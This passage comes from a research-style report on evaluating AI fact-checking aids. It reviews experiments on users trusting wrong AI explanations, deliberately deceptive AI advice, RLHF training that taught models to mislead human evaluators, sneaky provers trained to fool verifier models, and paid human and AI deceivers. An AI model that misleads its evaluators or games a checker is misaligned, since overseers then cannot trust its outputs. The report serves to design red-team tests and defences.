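ChatGPT had labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines correctly, but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called 4 true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. Users' belief in the 4 true headlines it had called false fell by 12.8 points, and their belief in the 2 false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Correctly labelling a headline as true made people 11.1 points more willing to share it, but an unsure verdict on a false headline also raised willingness to share, by 9.8 points.

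*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reused these data, counted "unsure" as wrong, and put the model's accuracy at 52%. The fact-checks were much more informative than that figure suggests. Someone who rejected every headline that ChatGPT called false and accepted all the others would have judged 34 of the 40 correctly, or 85%. Participants had no way of knowing that headlines marked "unsure" were usually true. This rule is easy to find after the fact and might fail on other headlines, but it suggests that a builder could sometimes improve an aid without improving the model, by telling users how often claims given each verdict have turned out to be true.

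People who chose to reveal the fact-checks were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labelled false. They may have chosen to see fact-checks for headlines they already found believable, so the difference doesn't show that the labels increased belief. DeVerna and colleagues don't treat it as causal.

### How an aid passes on its errors

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when an aid is wrong. They gave 20 claims to each of 80 crowdworkers, with 16 people assigned to each of five formats. The claims had been written to fool people, and half were true. Without help, the crowdworkers judged 59% correctly. With a short explanation from ChatGPT, which included its verdict, they reached 74%. Wikipedia passages raised accuracy about as much, to 73%, but took people 2.5 minutes per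 claim, compared with 1 minute for an explanation. Discernment, measured as hit rate minus false-alarm rate, rose from about 18 points to 48 with explanations and 46 with passages.

ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. On the claims it got right, its explanations raised people's accuracy from 61% to 87%. On the claims it got wrong, they lowered accuracy from 49% to 35%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

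When people did catch an error, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled it false, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his grave in the Bronx. Readers can spot such a contradiction without outside knowledge, which makes it much easier to catch than a wrong explanation that is consistent.

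People also follow wrong advice on subjects where they already have strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 Americans judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions, a single AI consultant, GPT-4o, argued for a randomly assigned answer. In others, two copies of the model debated opposite sides, and the judge could question both.

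The consultant lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, because two large, opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Based on totals from the paper's breakdown of sessions, a consultant who argued for the correct answer raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, and one who argued for the wrong answer lowered it from 61% to 37%.

Consultants were still more persuasive when they had the correct answer. They persuaded 75% of the judges who had disagreed with them, compared with 51% when they had the wrong answer. But most judges had started out right, so the wrong consultants had more people to mislead, and the overall gains and losses were about equal. Among judges who had started out right, wrong consultants changed the minds of 60% of those with mainstream views, compared with 39% of the sceptical ones.

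Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and Rahman and colleagues present it as clearly better than a consultant. Their comparison depends on a consultant that is right only about half the time. If judges' responses to a consultant didn't change with how often it was right, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave them more accurate than debate did. Many assistants are right more often than that on ordinary questions, although perhaps not on contested ones. The human results cover only COVID-19, because only language models judged the study's climate claims.

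An aid can also be designed to mislead. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 people rate 20 headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). Participants then received feedback from an AI, about half of it deceptive, and could revise their ratings. Some got only a verdict, and others also got an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model.

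A deceptive verdict alone lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points and raised belief in false ones by 0.71, which narrowed the gap in belief by 2.43 points. Adding a deceptive explanation lowered belief in true headlines by another 0.72 and raised belief in false ones by another 0.32, which brought the total narrowing to 3.47 points. These figures probably compare deceptive feedback with honest feedback. Deceptive explanations made ratings 14 percentage points less accurate than no feedback did, which is a much smaller change.

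Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones do, because ratings moved further after deceptive explanations. A simpler explanation is that ratings had more room to move away from the truth. Someone who first gives a true headline a 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. There is stronger evidence that a false explanation adds to the effect of a false verdict, because it comes from comparing two kinds of deceptive feedback.

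With trivia, explanations made no significant difference. The ground truth in such tests can also be wrong. One of the paper's trivia examples treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and labels the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

Reflective people were not significantly better protected from deceptive feedback on headlines. People who said they knew a subject well were somewhat more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. But belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation's logic visibly failed to support its verdict. This fits the finding by Si and colleagues that people catch contradictions.

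Training can remove flaws like these without making a model more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model predicting the ratings. One model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote programs. Readers had three minutes to judge an answer. Experienced programmers had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

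Training barely changed how often the models were correct. But people's acceptance of wrong answers to the reading questions rose from 41% to 65% under one version of the training and from 47% to 70% under another. Acceptance of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%. The programmers' overall approval rate rose by 14.3 points and their error rate by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. Acceptance of correct programs therefore stayed about the same, and discernment fell by about 18 points.

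The models had learned to defend wrong answers more consistently, with better chosen or more convincingly invented evidence. Training rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that programmers mostly write simple ones. Its faulty programs then passed tests that the programmers wrote, and were also harder to read. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they hadn't become lazy.

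The models were small and trained on narrow tasks, and Wen and colleagues didn't test evaluators of different ability or give them more time, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a commercial assistant. The experiment still shows that W can fall while p stays the same. A builder who measures only the model's accuracy would miss that fall.

### Formats that let users check

The best comparison of formats comes from Si and colleagues, who gave different people different kinds of help with claims from the same set. The table separates the claims by whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation gave the right verdict.

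| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Every format improved accuracy when ChatGPT was right, but only the two that gave no single verdict did not reduce accuracy when it was wrong. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, those two raised accuracy only slightly above the unaided 49%. The figures in the right-hand column are imprecise because each person saw only about four of these claims.

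Showing people ChatGPT's case for and against each claim raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when its usual one-sided explanation was wrong. When that explanation was right, accuracy dropped from 87% to 73%, because ChatGPT often invented a plausible case for the wrong side and people chose whichever side seemed stronger. For example, when asked to support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, ChatGPT ranked him third in all-time wins instead of fifth.

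In the COVID-19 experiment, debate, which gives each side a chance to reply, protected correct beliefs better than a single consultant did. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Judges' confidence was also closer to their accuracy after a debate. Debate's advantage was less clear for correcting mistakes. Judges who had been confidently wrong changed to the right answer in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

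Source material takes longer to read but gives users something to check a verdict against. This advantage also holds outside Wikipedia and general-knowledge claims. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using a full document, a few passages retrieved from it, or a model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With passages, people did about as well as with the full document and worked faster. Explanations were also quick, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate. Long answers could make this over-reliance worse.

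In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing people passages and an explanation together didn't combine the benefits of the two. People took slightly longer than with passages alone, and when ChatGPT was wrong, their accuracy was 43%, compared with 54% for passages alone. That difference is uncertain because there were so few participants. Still, a builder shouldn't assume that adding links to sources will solve the problem, because a verdict can influence how people read the sources.

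When an AI aid gives a verdict without an explanation, users have no reasoning to check, but they also have fewer reasons to believe an error. For the headlines in the experiment by Danry and colleagues, a wrong verdict did less harm alone than with an explanation. Whether to show explanations may therefore depend on whether users can judge them. An explanation that contradicts itself can help a careful reader notice the error, but one that cites an invented report gives most readers only false confidence.

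*Questions.* An assistant could instead ask what source a report cites, or whether its evidence supports its conclusion. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry and others, 2023) found that people judged the logic of arguments better when an AI framed its explanations as questions. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason: people who use assistants that "tell" rather than "ask" report going along with them because they sound knowledgeable. Questions are a promising format, but a format that helps people spot bad logic may not help them spot false facts. An assistant that is wrong can also ask leading questions, so a builder would need to test questions generated from wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

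### Whether a more accurate model removes the problem

The best argument for one-sided explanations is that they would make users more accurate than passages would if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. With the measured values for explanations, where R is 0.87 and W is 0.35, a model that is right 95% of the time would bring its users to about 84% accuracy, compared with about 78% for passages on the same mix of claims. Even if users never noticed an error, so that W fell to zero, the same model would bring them to about 83%.

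Two of the experiments support this optimism. The human fact-checks show that good corrections can raise discernment substantially, and ChatGPT 3.5 failed on the same headlines largely because it couldn't confirm true ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct instead of seeming correct, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often with wrong answers. On this view, over-reliance comes mainly from inaccurate models and bad training, and builders should focus on fixing those.

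The opposing argument is that a better model's remaining errors could be more convincing. ChatGPT tended to be wrong about claims that were also harder for people, who got 49% of them right without help, compared with 61% of the others. Better models will probably also make fewer of the contradictions that now give errors away, so W could fall as p rises, although users would still be right more often on average.

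How serious this is depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose people check 1,000 claims with a model that is 95% accurate. With explanations instead of passages, they would judge 76 more claims correctly among the 950 the model got right, but about 10 fewer among the 50 it got wrong. So explanations are the better choice unless an error on one of those 50 does more than about eight times as much harm as an error on one of the rest.

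Even an aid that is nearly always right could leave its users worse at judging claims on their own. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month as they judged real and AI-generated news items, discussed them with GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. Before the study, the researchers removed the 6 of 55 items that their system got wrong, so the assistant was as accurate as they could make it. Accuracy rose by 21% with the assistant, but by the fourth week accuracy without it was 15.3% lower than at the start, mainly because people became worse at recognising fake items.

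This result suggests that the assistant may have weakened people's judgement, but doesn't prove it. Everyone in the study used the assistant, so there was no control group to show whether performance would have declined anyway through boredom or chance differences between items. The sessions were also short, with only a few new items in each. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that accuracy alone is enough, particularly for a tool people will sometimes have to do without.

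An aid's accuracy also doesn't protect users when whoever controls it wants to mislead them. The consultants in the COVID-19 experiment did harm because the researchers had assigned them the wrong answer, and a more capable model might have defended it better.

A more accurate model should remove most of the average harm from over-reliance, but a builder can't tell from its accuracy what happens on the claims it still gets wrong. The builder has to measure W directly, which gets harder as the model improves. Estimating W to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 judgements of claims on which the aid is wrong. If the aid errs 5% of the time, collecting that many requires about 7,700 judgements in total, and more once the analysis allows for repeated judgements by the same person.

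Adding wrong verdicts on purpose would take much less work than collecting real errors, but could make the aid seem less reliable than it is. Deliberate errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the model's own, so testers should collect as many real errors as they can and report the two kinds separately.

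## Testing the tool with people and models paid to deceive

In the tests described so far, the aid either made its errors by accident or was assigned them by researchers. A motivated deceiver, meaning a person or model rewarded for making false claims succeed, searches for the errors that best serve that goal. A fact-checking assistant that catches 95% of ordinary false claims may catch far fewer of those someone has rewritten ten times to get past it.

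Builders need separate tests for three kinds of deceiver. An outsider writes misleading content that the tool will assess, such as an advert for a fake remedy worded to get past a fact-checker. A user has the tool argue for a false claim, such as that a rival candidate took bribes. An operator configures the tool to mislead its users, perhaps by adding hidden instructions to a licensed assistant. A good result against one kind is weak evidence about the others. An assistant that refuses to write a false argument may still rate the same argument as sound when an outsider submits it, and an operator may be able to switch off the refusals.

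### What each deceiver should get

A fair test gives each deceiver roughly what a real one would have.

| | Outsider | User | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Submits content and sees the verdict | Every feature that customers have | Hidden instructions, choice of sources and, if customers can buy it, further training |
| Knowledge | Public documentation and past verdicts | The same, plus practice with the tool | How the tool works and who uses it |
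| Time | Days, with many tries per claim | Hours per claim | Weeks to configure and adjust |
| Reward | A bonus for each false claim passed | A bonus for each judge persuaded | A bonus for each user misled |
| Control | People paid the same to get true claims passed | People paid the same to argue for true claims with the tool | People paid the same to steer users to the truth |

Without the control, a low success rate for deceivers could mean that the tool rejects nearly everything. Both teams therefore need the same pay, time, access and number of claims.

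How much access an outside tester should get is debatable. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter the claim, the evidence that a fact-checker retrieves, or both. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) concentrates on claims, arguing that attackers can't easily control the evidence when a fact-checker searches the open web. That is reasonable for a lone hoaxer, but a well-funded group can publish its own pages and hope that the tool finds them. Builders of tools for politics or health should therefore test planted evidence too, using a private copy of the search results so that nobody else is misled.

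Google DeepMind researchers have a useful design for testing the operator's role in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine studies with 10,101 participants. They gave a model a covert goal. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they let it choose its own method. Comparing the two shows whether an operator who wants to manipulate people also needs to know how. The control group made decisions using static information cards instead of AI. To learn whether a tool favours truth, a builder would have to add a group whose model covertly steers people towards the right answer.

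### Scoring the attacks

The simplest score is the share of attempts in which the tool or the judge accepts a false claim. Testers can also divide the deceptive team's total costs by its number of successes to get the cost per success, which is easier to compare with what a real deceiver stands to gain. If both teams have equal budgets, testers can calculate the truth advantage under attack by subtracting the deceptive team's acceptance rate from the truthful team's.

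In an invented example, each team has £5,000 and 200 claims to get past a fact-checker. The deceptive team succeeds with 20 false claims (10%, at £250 each) and the truthful team with 150 true ones (75%, at £33 each), so the truth advantage is 65 points. Readers without the tool accept 35% of the same false claims and 80% of the true ones, an advantage of 45 points. The tool's differential balance under attack is 65 − 45 = 20 points, even though the tool also blocks a few true claims that readers would have accepted.

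An acceptance rate means little unless testers say what counts as an attempt. If each submission has a 7% chance of being accepted and the outcomes are independent, a deceiver who may try ten times per claim will get about 52% of claims accepted.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) tests the outsider role against a classifier that labels short personal stories as truthful or deceptive. The classifier had an AUC of 0.86 before the attack. People and the language model Llama 3.3 each received a story that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. They had ten tries to reverse the label by rewording the story without changing its meaning, and they saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after every try.

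People made 53% of the deceptive stories pass as truthful. Llama did so with 91%, and reached its best version after an average of 2.4 tries, compared with 4.2 for people. When the task was to make a truthful story look deceptive, people succeeded 52% of the time and Llama only 4%. The text analysis suggests that people deliberately used cues to deception, while Llama made generic changes that signal truth, even when it was supposed to make a story look deceptive. Testing this classifier only with people would greatly underestimate how easily a liar with a language model could pass, while testing it only with Llama would miss that people can discredit honest accounts.

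The same experiment shows how a measure of discernment can miss a successful attack. After Llama's rewrites, AUC was still 0.77, because the truthful stories usually scored even higher than the reworded lies. But at its fixed threshold, the classifier accepted nine lies in ten. Testers should therefore report acceptance rates at the setting customers will use.

The cost per success also depends on which attempts testers count. Participants earned £9 an hour and took about 26 minutes, so each was paid roughly £3.90. At a success rate of just over half, each success seems to cost about £7.50. But Pfründer and colleagues recruited 330 people and excluded 107, either for failing attention checks or because their rewrites had strayed furthest from the original meaning. Dividing all 330 people's wages by the number of valid successes gives about £11 per success. A real deceiver would also pay for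 failed work, but might not care whether the meaning had changed.

The experiment lacks the control described above, because nobody tried to get the classifier to accept a truthful story it had wrongly rejected. If Llama's changes make any story look truer, honest people could use Llama too, and the harm to the classifier's balance might be smaller than the 91% suggests.

### What a run of failures shows

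Suppose deceivers make 60 attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in twenty. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by n, after n failures and no successes. Testers need about 300 failures in a row to get the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to get it down to 0.1%.

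A 5% success rate is a serious weakness if a deceiver can easily try again. A deceiver who makes 20 independent attempts at that rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule holds only if attempts are independent, and they rarely are when a few people make many attempts each. If six people make ten attempts each and the correlation between one person's attempts is 0.2, the 60 attempts provide about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the limit rises from 5% to about 13%. Testers therefore learn more by hiring 60 people for one attempt each than six people for ten, although the six will become more skilled.

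If one of the 60 attempts succeeds, the limit is nearly 8%. Builders who then fix that weakness shouldn't just report the other 59 attempts as failures, because the fix has changed the tool. They need to run a fresh set of attempts, ideally with people who didn't take part in the original test.

The 5% limit applies only to attacks like those the team tried. Sixty failed attempts to deceive the tool by rewording a claim are no evidence about whether planted sources would deceive it. Testers should list the types of attack they tried and calculate a limit for each. Ten failed attempts at each of six types give an upper limit of about 26% for each type, much higher than the 5% overall.

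Some tools can escape this restriction by design. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a person who checks an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and the person checks one at random, a faulty schedule has at least a 1% chance of failing, however cleverly the AI argues. The guarantee holds even for attacks that nobody has thought of, because the AI can't know which requirement will be checked. But the method takes many checks. If the person carries out each one correctly 90% of the time, a faulty schedule may pass a single check 99.1% of the time, and it takes more than 300 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting it below 5%. The method also works only for claims that can be divided into a complete list of checkable requirements, and most political and scientific arguments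 can't be.

### Paid persuaders in a quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment with rewarded deceivers on both sides. Many papers cite an earlier version as Schoenegger and colleagues (2025). In the main study, 888 people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders, who earned money when the quiz taker picked the answer they were promoting. For each question, chance decided whether the persuader would promote the right or wrong answer.

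| | Right answers when the persuader was truthful | Right answers when the persuader was deceptive | Differential balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | 70.2% | (baseline) |
| Paid humans | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) | −2.9 |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans both when truthful and when deceptive, but its larger effects didn't favour truth. Its balance, the accuracy gained when it was truthful minus the accuracy lost when it was deceptive, was −2.9 points, well within the range of chance. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, people working alone got 75.3% right. The model raised accuracy by 8.3 points when truthful and lowered it by 17.5 when deceptive, a balance of −9.2.

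The limits of the scale explain at least part of this. People working alone got most questions right, so in the main study truthful persuaders could raise accuracy by only about 30 points, while deceptive ones could lower it by about 70. Claude achieved 41% of the possible change when it was truthful and 22% when it was deceptive. The paid humans achieved 26% and 11%. By this measure, truth had a clear advantage in both cases.

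The questions also varied in quality. One asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong", and any deceiver would have struggled to defend the false answer. The answers to the forecasting questions were not yet known, so Claude had to treat the outcome it thought more likely as correct.

Over the session, Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by 1.6 points with each question, while its success rate with right answers didn't fall significantly. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, but the human persuaders did not. Quiz takers who had confidently held on to a right answer against Claude followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Those who resisted a human showed no such drop, which suggests that the drop with Claude didn't occur just because people who resist once are harder to persuade. A test in which each judge meets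 the deceiver only once could therefore overstate how well a deceptive AI would do over repeated encounters.

### Models trained to mislead a checker

A builder can also train a model to deceive the tool. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). One language model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be correct. In every round, the researchers trained the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions. They then trained the prover to write solutions that the verifier scored highly, rewarding correct ones in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. They added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

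The researchers wanted the verifier to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and to reject incorrect solutions from any prover of the same kind (soundness). To measure soundness, they counted the training steps that a new sneaky prover needed before at least 95% of its solutions were wrong and the verifier scored those as highly as correct ones. This number, which measures how much computing a successful attack takes, rose over the rounds. After the initial round, none of three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 steps when the verifier used a hundredth of the prover's computing power. When it used a thousandth, two of the three kept succeeding until round 4.

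When the prover and verifier were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover so similar to the verifier can easily predict the verifier's mistakes. If they are right, a builder who uses the same model to attack and to check will find it hard to train the checker to resist the attacks.

The evidence about human judges is weaker. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, they became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky ones. If most of the helpful solutions they saw were correct, both changes could have occurred because the contractors became more willing to accept whatever they read. The researchers also describe the pilot study that produced the result for sneaky solutions as potentially flawed, and they call their set of attacks "far from complete".

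Later work has filled only some of these gaps. A model trained to write checkable solutions solves fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses this side effect by using a separate model to translate finished solutions into a form that is easier to check, so the solver's accuracy doesn't suffer. Future studies still need to measure the benefit for human readers.

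Zhang and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no special training in deception, to mislead the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet had to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 hard science questions while Haiku questioned it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). When the researchers also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 14%). The difference between the two results could be due to chance.

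These rates look low, but Haiku was also strict with true answers. When Sonnet answered the same questions honestly, Haiku accepted only 67% of its correct answers without a revision. It also accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes (15%), a higher rate than for the deliberate lies. The numbers are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that honest mistakes happen on questions that are hard for both models. The deliberate lies covered every question, including ones where Haiku could easily spot a wrong answer.

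A deceiver who could choose the subject would pick a hard one. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's honest mistakes and 25% of its correct answers. In a stronger pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 and accepted 73% of its correct answers, but still accepted 37% of its mistakes.

### Whether hired deceivers are good enough

The main objection to these tests is that hired deceivers are weaker and less committed than real ones. A propagandist may have months to work, a team and a cause. The people who attacked the story classifier earned the same whether or not they succeeded. The human persuaders in the quiz averaged 14 words per conversation, compared with Claude's 70. Many people also dislike lying, even when paid, which may have held back the human advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Paying a truthful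 team the same amount doesn't correct for this, because its members have no such reluctance.

Testers can respond by hiring people who are better at persuading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much that helps. Their persuaders tried to move people towards one of ten British policy positions in a text chat. The researchers measured agreement on a 0–100 scale and compared it with agreement in a control group that chatted about something non-political.

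| Persuaders | Pay and preparation | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour and bonuses, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour and prizes, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour and bonuses, 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
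| The same debaters after coaching | As above, with 8 more hours to study the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Skill and preparation roughly doubled the effect, so a test with random members of the public can badly underestimate expert deceivers. But returns diminished quickly. The coaching improved the debaters by only 1 point over their earlier performance, which could be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average. Even when 18 canvassers sought donations for a charity that their firm had represented for seven years, they increased donations by 7 pence in the pound, while AI increased them by 21.

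The AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. They had also disabled copying and pasting, so the experiment didn't test people working with an AI's help. A real deceiver would probably use an AI, and testers who want a realistic human team should allow it.

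The experiment can't show whether truth had an advantage, because the topics were policy positions. But two of its findings are a reason for concern. Across groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. And the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied. These findings are correlations, because the experiment didn't randomly assign persuaders to be inaccurate.

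Testers can also use language models to deceive. Jones and Bergen point out that these models don't face the social, emotional or reputational consequences that discourage people from deceiving. Some models refuse or concede when asked to defend falsehoods, so testers simulating a well-resourced deceiver should use one that complies.

Varying how much time the teams get answers the objection more directly. A builder could give some teams a day, some a week and some a month. If the teams given a month do better than those given a week, real deceivers with even more time will probably do better than any of the teams. If success has levelled off by then, extra commitment may add little, at least for the same kinds of attack.

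Hired deceivers can also be more effective than real ones. The story classifier's attackers saw its confidence after every try, which few public tools would show. The persuaders' audience had agreed to chat, typically for 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a lasting change of mind takes several times more effort than an immediate one.

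A paid team's success rate is a poor predictor of how often real deceivers will succeed, even before they change tactics in response to the released tool. It is much more useful for comparing two versions of a tool, provided that equally skilled teams attack both with the same budget. If a hired amateur gets a dangerous false claim past the tool in an afternoon, the tool has a real weakness, even if the amateur had little commitment to the task.

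## Modelling how adversaries adapt

Paid deceivers attack a tool for a few days or weeks before its release, but adversaries can watch it for years afterward and change their tactics or claims.

A test with a fixed set of claims will usually overstate the protection a tool gives. Suppose a builder tests a fact-checking assistant on 1,000 false claims from a fact-checking site's archive, and it catches 90% of them. The people who wrote those claims were trying to fool readers, and the assistant didn't exist yet. Once it is popular, people whose claims it catches have a reason to try something else, while those whose claims it misses can carry on as before. The mix of false claims can shift towards ones the assistant misses even if nobody studies it, because people imitate claims that spread, and the claims it catches will spread less.

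A test that only lets deceivers reword their claims misses part of how they adapt. A deceiver whose forged hospital record keeps getting flagged can drop the record and claim instead that staff are too frightened to talk. The expected agent score has a similar gap, since it lets an advocate switch to the true side when honesty is rewarded more, but not to a different falsehood.

### A game between the builder and the deceiver

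Economists model this kind of situation as a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The builder moves first by releasing the tool. The deceiver studies it and then picks the tactic and claim with the highest payoff:

Payoff = V × s − k

V is what a successful deception is worth to the deceiver, s is the chance that it succeeds when the tool is in use, and k is what the attempt costs. A builder who expects deceivers to adapt should choose the design that works best after they have done so, which may not be the one that works best on old claims.

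In an invented example, deceivers can fabricate evidence, mislead people with selected true facts, or make claims nobody can check, such as rumours about a politician's private motives. Without the tool, each of these three tactics succeeds 40% of the time.

| Tactic | Share of deceptions before release | Success with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 70% | 10% |
| Selective true facts | 20% | 35% |
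| Uncheckable claims | 10% | 45% |

If deceivers keep the old mix of claims, their average success rate falls from 40% to 0.7 × 10% + 0.2 × 35% + 0.1 × 45% = 18.5%. A builder who tested the tool on old claims would report that it cuts successful deception by more than half. But if every deceiver switches to uncheckable claims, the average becomes 45%, which is worse than having no tool.

How many of them move depends on the cost of switching. Suppose a success is worth £100, and the only possible switch is to uncheckable claims. Someone who fabricates evidence gains 35 percentage points by switching, worth £35 per attempt. Someone who palters gains 10 points, worth £10. If switching costs everyone the same amount per attempt, the results are:

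| Cost of switching | Who switches | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Under £10 | Everyone | 45% |
| £10 to £35 | Fabricators only | 43% |
| Over £35 | Nobody | 18.5% |

The tool helps only if switching costs more than £35. Real deceivers would differ, so suppose instead that their costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, C. For any C of at least £35, the share of fabricators who switch is 35/C and the share of palterers is 10/C, and the average success rate becomes:

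18.5 + (0.7 × 35 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 × 10) / C = 18.5 + 877.5 / C

With a maximum cost of £100, deceptions succeed about 27% of the time, and more than half of the tool's apparent benefit remains. With a maximum of £50, they succeed 36% of the time. The benefit disappears when the maximum falls to about £41, or an average cost of roughly £20.

These thresholds rise with the value of a successful deception. If a success is worth £10,000 instead of £100, the break-even maximum is about £4,100. The tool therefore protects least against the deceivers with the most to gain. Language models probably lower the cost of switching too, because a model can write a rumour as easily as it can invent a statistic. Some deceivers can't switch, though. Anyone who wants to send voters to the wrong polling station has to name a polling station, and a tool can check that.

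Success rates don't measure two possible benefits of the tool. First, some deceivers may give up. If fabricating evidence costs £20 per attempt, the tool turns an average profit of £20 into a loss of £10, and a forger with no other skills will stop. Second, a believed claim may do less harm if it is uncheckable than if it rests on fabricated evidence. A vague rumour about a vaccine, for example, may put off fewer patients than a forged trial. In the example, the tool would still reduce total harm after every deceiver had switched to uncheckable claims, provided that a successful uncheckable claim did less than 89% (40/45) as much harm as the average successful deception did before.

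Adaptation can also remove most of a tool's differential balance without making it negative. Suppose the tool raises belief in true claims from 60% to 70%. Its balance is 10 − (18.5 − 40) = 31.5 points at the old mix, and 10 − (45 − 40) = 5 points after everyone has switched. The builder could still truthfully say that the tool favours truth, even though deceivers now succeed more often than they did without it.

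A builder who expects deceivers to adapt might prefer a tool that lets through 25% of fabricated evidence, 30% of selective facts and 30% of uncheckable claims. It might do this by telling users plainly when a claim has no evidence behind it. At the old mix, 26.5% of deceptions succeed, so this tool does worse than the original design in a test on old claims. But after deceivers have adapted, 30% succeed, compared with 45% with the original design.

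### Why unlabelled falsehoods can gain credibility

In the example, uncheckable claims succeed more often with the tool than without it. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) offer a possible explanation in *The Implied Truth Effect*. When readers see warnings on some false headlines, they may assume that somebody has checked the headlines without warnings and found nothing wrong.

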